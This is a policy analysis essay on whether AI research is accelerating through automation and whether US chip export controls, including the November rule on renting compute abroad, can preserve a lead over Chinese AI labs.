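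Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported doubts about the company's conclusions, and there are also reasons to doubt its productivity figures. Anthropic profits when people believe that its models are unusually capable. It says its figure of eight times as much code per engineer overstates the true gain. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported about four times the normal output, but people are poor judges of their own productivity gains. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in early 2025 that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. In a later study, AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for some of the same developers and 4% for new recruits, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true gain could be much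 larger because the experiment missed some of the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI.

The loop requires models to improve faster, and more code does not guarantee that. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model can speed up progress without automated researchers.

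METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring the loop. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the range as 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and the figure drops to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders cannot check that attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

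*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that doubling the pace of overall progress implies a far larger change in the researchers' own work. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Overall progress comes partly from bigger training runs, so doubling it through software alone requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If experiments and labour contribute equally to better algorithms, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

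Cotra sees the start of a process that could compound very quickly. But if researchers work ten times as fast and progress only doubles, something other than their labour is limiting progress, and experiment compute is the obvious candidate. A single doubling is also compatible with λ/β below 1, since a lab that suddenly gains a large automated workforce will speed up for a while even if returns then diminish. Evidence that the loop sustains itself would require Anthropic's pace to keep rising while its compute grew no faster than before. One year of data is too little to show this, though METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

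OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides similar evidence. It reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of their own. Experiments per active experimenter had reached a record high, but so had the compute available to them. More than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little of the high-level planning. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important constraint as other constraints ease.

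Until recently, Google DeepMind's evidence pointed the other way. In October 2026, the company reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and investment. But some weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

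The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the loop runs on its own. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, but several versions of one generation are weak evidence of faster research. AI could also be contributing a lot while the trend stays steady, if its contribution only offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The October report is the better evidence about speed because it rests on a measured trend, but it does not rule out that Anthropic has pulled ahead of Google in automating research.

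### Distillation, theft and published research

In the simple model, the Chinese lab has to discover every improvement for itself. In practice it can copy many of them.

Distillation is the cheapest way for a rival to catch up, but it works only on models whose answers outsiders can obtain, and labs use their newest models internally before selling them. If a new generation takes a year to develop, a rival can distil each one soon after its release and stay a few months behind. If it takes three weeks, the models on sale will be several generations behind the ones the lab uses internally. A leader can also refuse to sell its best model, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos Preview, but it then gives up revenue that would pay for more chips. Distillation is therefore a serious threat to the lead in a slow takeoff and a much smaller one in a fast takeoff.

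Stealing the weights would immediately give the rival the leader's unreleased model. Once AI does the research, the stolen model could also do the rival's research, though the rival would still have fewer chips to run it on. With a tenth of the compute and a λ of 0.5, the Chinese lab in the example would start level after the theft and then improve about a third as fast as the American one. If it stole the weights every six months, it would never fall behind by more than about four months' worth of American progress. Poor security could therefore cancel most of what the chip controls had gained. The American lab's main remaining advantage would be that it could run ten copies of the model for every Chinese one.

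A thief could also take the methods, which are far smaller than the weights and, as Aschenbrenner warned, perhaps easier to steal. But they may be less useful to a lab with few chips. Gundlach and colleagues, whose results Tadepalli uses, retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for an efficiency gain of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023, of which 2,700-fold came from changes that depend on the scale of training and only about 2.6-fold from changes that don't. If current methods behave the same way, a lab that steals them but has only enough chips for small training runs will benefit much less. This is one study, and other measures of efficiency progress are far higher than 2.6-fold.

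New methods used to spread through published research, but leading companies now hold much of their research back. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to remove information that could speed up other developers. Secrecy protects a lead only partly, though, because most experiments fail, and a rival that learns only which approach succeeded can skip many of the failures. Followers therefore need less compute than leaders to reach the same point. The formula omits this effect, so the 26 months in the example are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for those inputs.

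### From better models to power

Even a secure lead in models would not be enough on its own to change the balance between states. In June, Anthropic wrote that recursive self-improvement would not by itself bring an immediate change in industrial production or in how societies organise. More intelligence, for example, cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Anthropic's policy paper on China, published a month earlier, said little about such delays.

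*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models technological research as a combination of thinking and physical inputs, such as laboratories and equipment. It gives thinking a weight of about 0.7, based on labour's share of American research spending. On that formula, a thousand times as much thinking with no new equipment would produce about 126 times as much research effort. But the formula lets thinking replace equipment without limit, which much military work does not allow. If a new missile needs twenty test flights, better engineers can reduce the number of failures but cannot skip the flights. The factory that makes the missiles then has to be built, staffed and supplied.

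The paper also predicts that AI will eventually cause rapid industrial growth, which could turn an early lead into a much larger stock of factories and weapons. The outcome would then depend on how much time the United States had to build. In the twelve-month takeoff, it would have 26 months, enough for some drones and perhaps a few new production lines. In the one-month takeoff, its lead in ability would be far larger, but it would have about two months to use it.

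A two-month lead could therefore be decisive only through a capability that needs almost no new hardware. Hacking is the most plausible candidate, and the one Aschenbrenner relied on. Anthropic reports that after Mythos Preview's first weeks of finding vulnerabilities, the bottleneck in cyber defence had moved from finding flaws to fixing them. An attacker with a much better model could exploit flaws before defenders fixed them. But disabling a nuclear-armed state's forces is much harder than breaking into many computers, and if an attack disrupted China's forces for only a few days, China could recover and retaliate.

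A slower way to make a lead last is to use it to renew the compute edge. Better AI could design better chips for allied factories to make, and revenue from better models could pay for more factories. The compute edge would then no longer be temporary. But chip factories take years to build, so the original edge, or the lead it produced, would have to last until the new ones were running.

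## How large is the compute edge, and can controls hold it for a few years?

Rhodium Group estimated in December 2026 that, without strict enforcement of the controls, the United States will have six or seven times as much AI compute in 2027 as Chinese companies can use. With strict enforcement, it would have about twelve times as much. The two estimates differ because of the American-designed chips that Chinese companies smuggle in, rent abroad or buy under licence, so the size of the edge over the next few years depends largely on enforcement.

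### Estimates of the edge

Rhodium compares two policies. In the first, President Trump strikes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent compute from the big American cloud providers. In the second, the administration and Congress stop smuggling and unlicensed renting and withdraw the H200 licences. Rhodium projects two outcomes for 2030 under each policy, depending on how well China expands its own chip production.

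| American compute as a multiple of China's | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American cloud providers | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

In the twelve-month takeoff described earlier, with λ at 0.5, raising the edge from 7 to 12 would lengthen the American lead from about 20 months to about 30.

For any given level of Chinese production, strict enforcement leaves the United States with a larger edge in 2030. But enforcement might push China to produce more. If it raised production from weak to strong, the US edge in 2030 would be 5 to 1, the same as under renting with weak production. Strict enforcement would then have given the United States a much larger edge in 2027 but no gain by 2030, a trade that the conditional version of the critical-window argument accepts.

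Rhodium's figures don't seem to include such an effect. If American compute in 2030 is 100 units, Chinese companies have 20 or 33 units when they can rent and about 6 or 20 when they can't, depending on how strong production is. Strong production therefore adds about 13 units with renting and 14 without. The ratios are rounded, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that Rhodium used the same two production paths for both policies.

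The ratio compares compute installed in the United States with compute available to Chinese firms anywhere. It leaves out American companies' data centres in other countries, so it probably understates the American edge. It may also count some chips on both sides, because Chinese companies can rent chips in the United States. Rhodium thinks Washington will most likely end up with an inconsistent mix of the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will keep it from committing to either.

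Other estimates measure different things. In May, Anthropic cited a study that gave the United States about 11 times China's compute if the government tightened access, which is close to Rhodium's 12. Anthropic's text doesn't name that study or the product-roadmap analysis behind its Huawei figures, and the company gains if Washington acts on such numbers. The Huawei figures put its output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Those ratios, 25 and 50 to 1, are far above Rhodium's, but they compare one year's output of two companies. Nvidia sells to the whole world, Huawei is not China's only chipmaker, and Chinese labs use many foreign chips. The roadmap figures are a better guide to how China would fare with only its own chips than to what it has now.

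According to the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, Nvidia's leading chips are each five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. That figure is unrelated to the 17 in Rhodium's table. A country can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them, if it can manufacture enough and has the electricity to run them.

Simply counting chips produces a much smaller ratio. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. The Chinese total consisted of 2.7 million weakened Nvidia chips designed for that market and 1.9 million Huawei chips, and most of the chips in each group were projected deliveries. The total excluded smuggled chips and rented foreign compute, so it understated what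 Chinese labs could use. But it also counted a Huawei chip the same as a far faster American one.

CSIS thinks the important measure is whether China can gather enough chips for one lab to match the largest American training runs, not how many chips each country has in total. With 4.6 million chips, China could fill a cluster of 100,000, the size of the largest American runs at the time, and possibly one of 500,000 or a million. CSIS expects the shortage to become decisive only when a single run needs millions of chips, around 2030. If the critical window comes in 2027 or 2028, the controls would start to limit training runs just after it. However, automated research makes national totals more important. A lab with hundreds of thousands of automated researchers can use every chip it has to run them and their experiments, so one large cluster would not be enough to keep up.

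### How American chips reach Chinese labs

In Rhodium's figures for 2027, moving from the first policy to strict enforcement cuts the compute available to Chinese companies by about two-fifths. The cut includes both legal and illegal compute under present rules.

Smuggling seems to have grown a great deal. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have ended up in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that would be 750,000 to a million chips. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 in early 2025.

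Nanos and colleagues draw their public evidence from trade statistics. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then on to China, Taiwan reports an export to Malaysia and China reports an import from Taiwan. Some mismatch is normal, but China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of this trade consists of ordinary servers, which anyone may sell in China. However, the average value of the servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia rose sharply in 2026, to between $350,000 and $450,000, which is the price of an AI server. They put the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026 and think re-exports from the United States are an even larger source.

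Average prices are indirect evidence, and some of China's direct imports could be licensed H200s, which also come from Taiwan. SemiAnalysis sells data on this supply chain, so it has both a commercial interest and unusual access. Even so, the estimate counts against Amodei's argument that smugglers would struggle to hide $10 billion of trade. Anthropic's own paper mentions a case in which prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. If the charge is right, one operation moved a quarter of the amount Amodei had in mind.

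Chinese companies could rent controlled chips openly because BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary still needed a licence to receive controlled chips, according to Holland & Knight (2026), but a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent them to that subsidiary. A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised in Parekh's *AI: Threading the US/China Needle* (2026), found that giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of compute for China's leading AI companies.

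The government knew about this gap. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to close it, but in May the bill was still pending in the Senate. In July the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, probably the most capable Chinese model. The White House said Moonshot had trained it on banned American chips in Thailand, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). By August a US agency was mapping how Chinese firms legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*.

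Licensed sales have so far been smaller. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s before shipments stopped, less than a quarter of the suspicious trade that Nanos and colleagues found for the year. The licence terms could allow much more, since the cap rises with American purchases of the same chip. The January rule, as published in the Federal Register, also forbids a seller to divert factory capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for American users, though neither BIS nor Nvidia can easily establish what a factory would have made instead. When factories are full, a chip made for China can mean one fewer for the United States, which narrows the edge by adding to China's compute while reducing America's.

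US officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of smuggling Nvidia chips to China, and it was also under investigation for giving Chinese customers remote access to American compute. According to press reports that Rhodium summarises, the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. A proposal to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, then stalled for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others pressed for it. Commerce listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on 23 November, after leaks about the company and Nvidia's chief executive became a public scandal. The government already had the legal power to act, so new rules would not have prevented the delay.

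### What the November rule closes and leaves open

The November rule ended the assumption that export controls don't cover renting. Morrison Foerster describes several provisions that make the rule's threshold of about 760 H200s hard to avoid. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't get under the threshold by splitting a cluster between two buildings. The rule also covers a data centre that buys its chips for non-Chinese customers and later takes on Chinese ones. A supplier can't avoid the rule by building the chips into foreign-made equipment.

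The first effects came before any licensing deadline. Nanos and colleagues write that Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Banks have paused loans for related projects, and some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. A company can decide that the business is too risky even if it isn't certain it would be refused a licence.

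Several gaps remain. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). ByteDance and Alibaba have large businesses of this kind, and outsiders cannot easily check whether a rented chip is ranking videos or training a language model. The threshold also applies to each data centre separately unless the centres are linked. In principle, fifty unlinked centres with 700 H200s each could serve Chinese customers without a licence. Those 35,000 chips would be poor for one large training run, which needs fast connections between chips, but quite useful for running finished models or many small experiments.

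Chinese companies can still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out. Putting chips in an American building involves no export. Rhodium's first scenario, in which Chinese companies rent through American cloud providers, would also be possible under the rule if the US government granted the licences. The government might even prefer this arrangement because it could see who was using the chips and cut off their access.

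Chips already abroad are harder to control. Under the rule, existing data centres above the threshold must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for an operator that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips, but weaker for one content to run its current chips until they wear out. The rule does not directly address chips already smuggled into China. To counter future smuggling, it relies on the licences for five likely transit countries and on Commerce's threat to penalise governments that tolerate evasion.

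Whether these measures preserve the compute edge for a few years depends on how many inspectors and prosecutors the government assigns to enforcement, and on whether it keeps the rule after its next negotiation with Beijing. Rhodium considers stopping smuggling and unregulated renting a precondition for either policy, including the lenient one. Washington could not bargain with access to American compute if Chinese companies could get the same compute without permission.

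### How long a rule takes to affect models

A ban on chip sales stops a country from buying more chips but lets it keep using the ones it has. By CSIS's count, Chinese companies bought about 790,000 A800s and H800s before the October 2023 update banned them. DeepSeek, which used H800s, released R1 fifteen months after that update. R1 mostly reflected purchases that the controls had allowed, though some commentators took it as proof that the controls had failed.

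The effect of chip controls builds up as the United States keeps buying chips. Suppose it starts with six times China's compute and doubles its own every year. If China could add nothing, the ratio would be 12 after one year and 24 after two. If China still grew its stock by half each year, the ratio would take nearly two and a half years to reach 12. A lab then spends some months training a model and more time testing it before release. For these reasons, a restriction on chip sales usually takes a year or two to make a visible difference to models.

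Restrictions on rented compute can work faster, because the owner can stop renting it out. A lab that loses its overseas cluster in February 2027 might have to delay a model it planned for the summer. A chip already in Shenzhen will keep working whatever BIS decides. Renting is therefore less dangerous for the United States than selling, provided the government is willing to cut off access when it matters.

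Controls on chipmaking equipment take the longest to have an effect. Factories can keep producing with the machines they have, and a new machine adds to the supply of compute only after engineers have installed it and raised the share of usable chips, and the factory has shipped enough chips to fill a data centre. If Congress passed new limits on equipment sales in 2027, they would probably make little difference to Chinese models before about 2030. Restrictions on servicing could act sooner, because the machines already in Chinese factories need regular maintenance and spare parts. Anthropic also wants to close loopholes around servicing.

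If automated AI research arrives in 2027 or 2028, new equipment controls would come too late to affect the critical window, and new limits on chip sales would take effect only just in time. Enforcing the existing rules on smuggling and renting would help most. Loosening the controls would take effect faster, since a lab can use a shipment of H200s as soon as it has installed them.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

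Chinese models are much closer to American ones than one might expect from the compute figures. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, an August 2026 Rhodium study by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, rates the United States and its allies as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure but level with China in AI models.

Government tests show a short gap between Chinese models and the best ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the best models. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3's hacking skills and found that it performed "significantly below" the newest leading models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations interprets that result as a gap of roughly six months in hacking,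 and puts China six to eight months behind overall.

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argues instead that China has caught up. He says Kimi K3 has overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. Rankings from the testing firm Artificial Analysis give him some support, placing the model above Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and behind only the two newest American models. But Moonshot has been accused of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) finds the hacking results consistent with that accusation. A model trained partly on a competitor's answers may do well on familiar benchmarks and worse on unfamiliar tasks. The estimate of six to eight months therefore still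 seems better supported than one of a few weeks.

The US lead appears to be shrinking. The Decoder reports that the UK institute estimated the gap for open models, whose weights anyone can download, at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Most of the leading open models are Chinese. But all these comparisons use released models. The gap between the labs' internal models matters more for automated research, and it may be larger.

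Amodei guesses that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls fourfold a year. By that rough measure, a sixfold shortage of compute would put Chinese labs about 15 months behind, twice the gap that McGuire estimates. Distillation and published research probably account for much of the difference. American companies may also spend a larger share of their compute on serving customers, which doesn't improve their next model.

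On the same assumption, each doubling of the compute edge adds six months. If strict enforcement raised the edge from 6 to 12, a gap of six to eight months would grow to 12 to 14, near the bottom of the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic thinks the United States could secure by 2028. The wider gap would take time to appear, for the reasons above. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, gives a lower figure, with Chinese models falling up to nine months behind under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A change from eight months to nine would be hard to distinguish from measurement error. Rhodium's compute figures and Anthropic's forecast both suggest a wider gap if enforcement is strict, but neither implies that Chinese labs will drop out of the competition.

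Measuring the gap in months also leaves out how many copies of a model each side can run. Kimi K3 is free to download but too large for an ordinary computer, and McGuire notes that almost all the specialised chips that can run it are American-made. China could have a model as good as America's and still have far fewer copies doing research.

### Did the controls cause the gap?

The United States would have some edge in compute even without controls. American AI companies have more revenue and easier access to investment, as Anthropic acknowledges. Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it appeared, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI (2026). A company of that size could not have bought a million Nvidia chips even if the law had allowed it. ByteDance and Alibaba have far more money, so the controls are more likely to have constrained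 them.

The best direct evidence comes from the people who run Chinese labs. Anthropic reports that top Chinese labs name compute scarcity as a chief constraint, which they blame on the export controls. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company described the effect of supplying American chips as "huge, really huge". These statements are fairly persuasive because the executives have little reason to help American supporters of the controls. But a company that has fallen behind has reason to blame a foreign government, and one that wants Beijing's permission to import chips has reason to exaggerate its need.

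Prices would be better evidence of whether the controls restrict supply. If they do, Chinese companies should pay more than American ones to buy or rent the same chip, and that premium should rise when enforcement tightens. If prices are the same, China's smaller stock is more likely due to a lack of money or demand.

Showing that the controls affect models also requires separating what Chinese labs achieve alone from what they get from the United States. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish homegrown capabilities, based on domestic compute, talent and data, from those derived from American sources, such as smuggled chips and distillation. The open-model gap seems to have narrowed since early 2025 while chip smuggling and renting grew. This could mean that compute matters less than supporters of the controls believe,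 or that it matters as much as they believe and Chinese labs have found enough of it.

The November rule should help distinguish these explanations. Moonshot, ByteDance and Alibaba have reportedly relied on chips in Southeast Asia, while other Chinese labs train more in China. If the labs that lose overseas compute in 2027 release models later or release weaker ones, and the others keep their previous pace, the loss of compute is the likely cause. If both groups slow down equally, the crackdown on distillation is at least as good an explanation.

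## Do controls speed up China's own chipmaking?

Many Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's chips now buy Huawei's instead. Opponents of the controls say these sales fund the industry that the United States wants to hold back. How much this weakens the critical-window argument depends on how many extra chips China makes as a result and when it makes them.

### Huang's case for selling

Jensen Huang has argued more persistently than anyone that controls speed up China's own chipmaking, and Nvidia stands to gain billions if he succeeds. He says Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to zero (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). Some months earlier, he called the controls a failure (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*).

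When a Chinese cloud company orders from Huawei instead of Nvidia, Huawei has more money to design its next chip and more work for SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, whose engineers get better with every batch. Programmers also adapt code written for CUDA, the software platform Nvidia has refined for nearly two decades, to run on Huawei's chips, which makes it easier for the next customer to switch. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* says Huawei has benefited most from the controls and that the company's executives openly acknowledge how much American policy helped.

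Huang seems to worry most about the software. In a clip from his April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*dwarkesh jensen case for chips china transcript*, 2026), he said it would be a "horrible outcome" for America if DeepSeek came out on Huawei first. Patel objected that a model like DeepSeek's can run on any company's chips. Huang answered that DeepSeek might optimise its models for Huawei's design, which would put American hardware at a disadvantage.

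The last part of the case is about revenue and leverage. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models the revenue, research spending and jobs that American chip companies would lose under four scenarios, up to a complete ban on sales to China. Washington would also lose leverage, since it can threaten to cut off sales only while China is still buying. In a statement to the Senate on 3 December (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026), Huang said America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. He also said that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country, so he is not asking for equal access.

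The revenue argument is weak while chips are scarce. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, says in CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* that every American AI company names compute as its greatest need. Nvidia can therefore find other buyers for most of the chips it withholds from China. Scarcity also limits Huawei's gains. If Chinese companies already buy every chip Huawei can make, keeping Nvidia out raises Huawei's prices but not the number of chips it sells this year. Jordamøn (2026), in *Two Can Play at That Game*, reports that bulk orders from ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had pushed up the price of Huawei's Ascend chips by about 20%.

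EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports Huang's warning that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market. His argument is stronger for investment in new factories than for current sales. A factory that opens in 2029 will be profitable only if it has customers then, and a ban on Nvidia makes it much more likely to have them.

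Huang also claims that China has no shortage, which undercuts his argument. In Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*, he says that Huawei had a record year, is "flourishing in our absence" and now exports its technology. But AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) in mainland China by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. That increase is hard to explain if buyers have all the chips they need. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collects such tensions in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. For example, Huang's position implies that American sales would make no difference to China's compute but would decide whether its developers stay on CUDA.

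### Chinese chipmaking before and after October 2022

Supporters of the controls, including Anthropic, reply that the controls cannot have caused China's drive for self-sufficiency because the drive began first. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) dates the national chip fund to 2014 and Made in China 2025 to 2015, whereas American chip controls began to take shape only after 2019.

The controls could still have made companies follow the government's plan to use domestic chips. The government had promoted those chips for years and paid for factories, but the big internet companies kept buying the best chips they could get, and Nvidia once had 95% of the Chinese market by Huang's figure. The controls changed that by making the best chips unavailable. This seems to be the strongest evidence that the controls sped up China's chipmaking, although Huawei's chips were also improving and would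 have won some customers anyway.

State spending has risen since 2022, too. A third national chip fund, launched in May 2024, has $47.5 billion, about as much as the first two combined. The Cipher Brief cites an industry estimate of well over $150 billion in state money between 2014 and 2030, but that total includes years before and after the controls began, so it can't show whether the controls made a difference. The Cipher Brief also reports that overall chip investment dipped slightly in early 2025 while spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53%. Money was moving towards the part of the supply chain where China is most exposed, though some companies may have been stockpiling machines before the next round of restrictions.

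The output figures are mixed. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* reports that China's share of the world memory-chip market rose from almost zero to 5% in five years, largely through one company, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). Much of that growth came before October 2022 or from projects already under way. SMIC's total capacity, most of which makes older kinds of chip, grew by only about a tenth in the year to September 2026, according to Tao (2026), *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the state-run Global Times. But Jordamøn, a commentator critical of the controls, reports that SMIC planned to double its capacity in 2026 for the 7-nanometre process that AI chips use. Huawei, he reports, aimed to make 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips by the end of the year and expected its AI chip revenue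 to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion. These are targets, but they suggest that Chinese production is growing fastest in the products that the United States restricts.

The two kinds of control have opposite effects on Chinese chip production. A ban on Nvidia's chips increases demand for Chinese ones, while a ban on equipment makes them harder to manufacture. Huang emphasises the first effect and FDD the second, and aggregate figures can't separate the two because both kinds of control began on the same day in 2022. If Huang is right about demand, the worst policy for the United States would be to ban chips and sell equipment freely. The H200 decision did roughly the reverse, so it was a fairly good test of his reasoning, which implies that the decision should have slowed China's switch to domestic chips.

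### Beijing's limits on American chips

The test went badly for him, because Beijing would not let its companies buy freely. After Washington authorised sales of the weaker H20 in August 2025, Chinese state guidance and media warned against relying on American chips, according to FDD. When the United States opened the way for sales of the H200 in January 2026, Chinese customs officers received instructions to block it, and officials told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their overseas operations, according to Jordamøn. American licences required the chips to stay in China, so Chinese companies had almost no legal way to buy the H200.

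In July, Beijing eased its limits on buying H200s slightly. Companies could apply to buy the chips if they specified how many they wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to a report by The Information cited in The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) adds that Chinese firms had asked for more than twice as many. Washington was prepared to allow far more. It had approved ten Chinese buyers, and James puts the American limit at up to 100,000 chips per company. If all ten had the same limit, the United States would have permitted up to a million.

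By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting approval to enter the mainland, two people told Reuters (via AsiaOne). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The 600,000 figure may be too high, because even at $20,000 a chip, far below the mainland price, the stock would be worth $12 billion, five times the H200 sales Nvidia reported for its latest quarter. Suppliers may still have owned most of the stock, which could explain the gap. But if the figure is roughly right, Beijing was holding back about as many H200s as Huawei hoped to make of its newest chip in a year, and the H200 has capabilities that Chinese chips don't yet match.

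Officials wanted the imported chips for training and preferred Chinese processors for inference, the work of running finished models. Analysts in Feng (2026), *Game-changer?*, say the aim is to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China remains focused on self-sufficiency. Under this arrangement, Nvidia sells China the chips that Huawei can't yet replace, so Huawei keeps the customers it can already serve and the sales do very little to slow it down. The sales give Chinese labs more compute in the meantime, but don't create the lasting dependence that was supposed to justify them.

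Critics of the controls have a reasonable explanation for Beijing's behaviour. Jordamøn argues that Washington showed Chinese planners for more than three years that it could revoke access to American chips, restore it and revoke it again. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* opposes sales but agrees that the controls damaged Chinese trust in American suppliers. Chinese customs seems unlikely to have blocked Nvidia's best chips in 2021, before anyone had threatened to withhold them.

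If the critics are right about this, the 2022 controls have already sped up substitution, but it doesn't follow that sales in 2027 would slow it down. Chinese officials who have come to see American supply as unreliable won't change their minds because a new administration offers a licence, especially when the next Congress may withdraw it. Nvidia's decision in November to stop shipping chips it still had permission to sell can only have reinforced that view. Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, attributed changes in its market to "national security dynamics", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Tao quotes a Chinese telecoms analyst who thinks a long halt could speed up the move to domestic chips.

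Rhodium Group describes both governments as engaged in self-denial, and their policies overlap oddly closely. Beijing's refusal of H200s keeps Chinese compute low in the years that supporters of the critical-window argument care about. Either Chinese leaders don't expect those years to be decisive, or they think depending on the United States during them would be worse than having less compute. They may also have counted on smuggled and rented chips to fill the gap.

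### Training and running models on Chinese chips

Chinese labs have made much more progress in running models on domestic chips than in training models on them. According to Just Security, DeepSeek relies on American chips for training and adapts its models to run on Chinese ones. Its V4 model runs on Huawei's Ascend 950PR, and Tao notes that an open-source project supports V4-Pro on several Ascend configurations. Running models is easier because a company can divide its users among many separate groups of chips, whereas slow links between chips or frequent faults hold up an entire training run.

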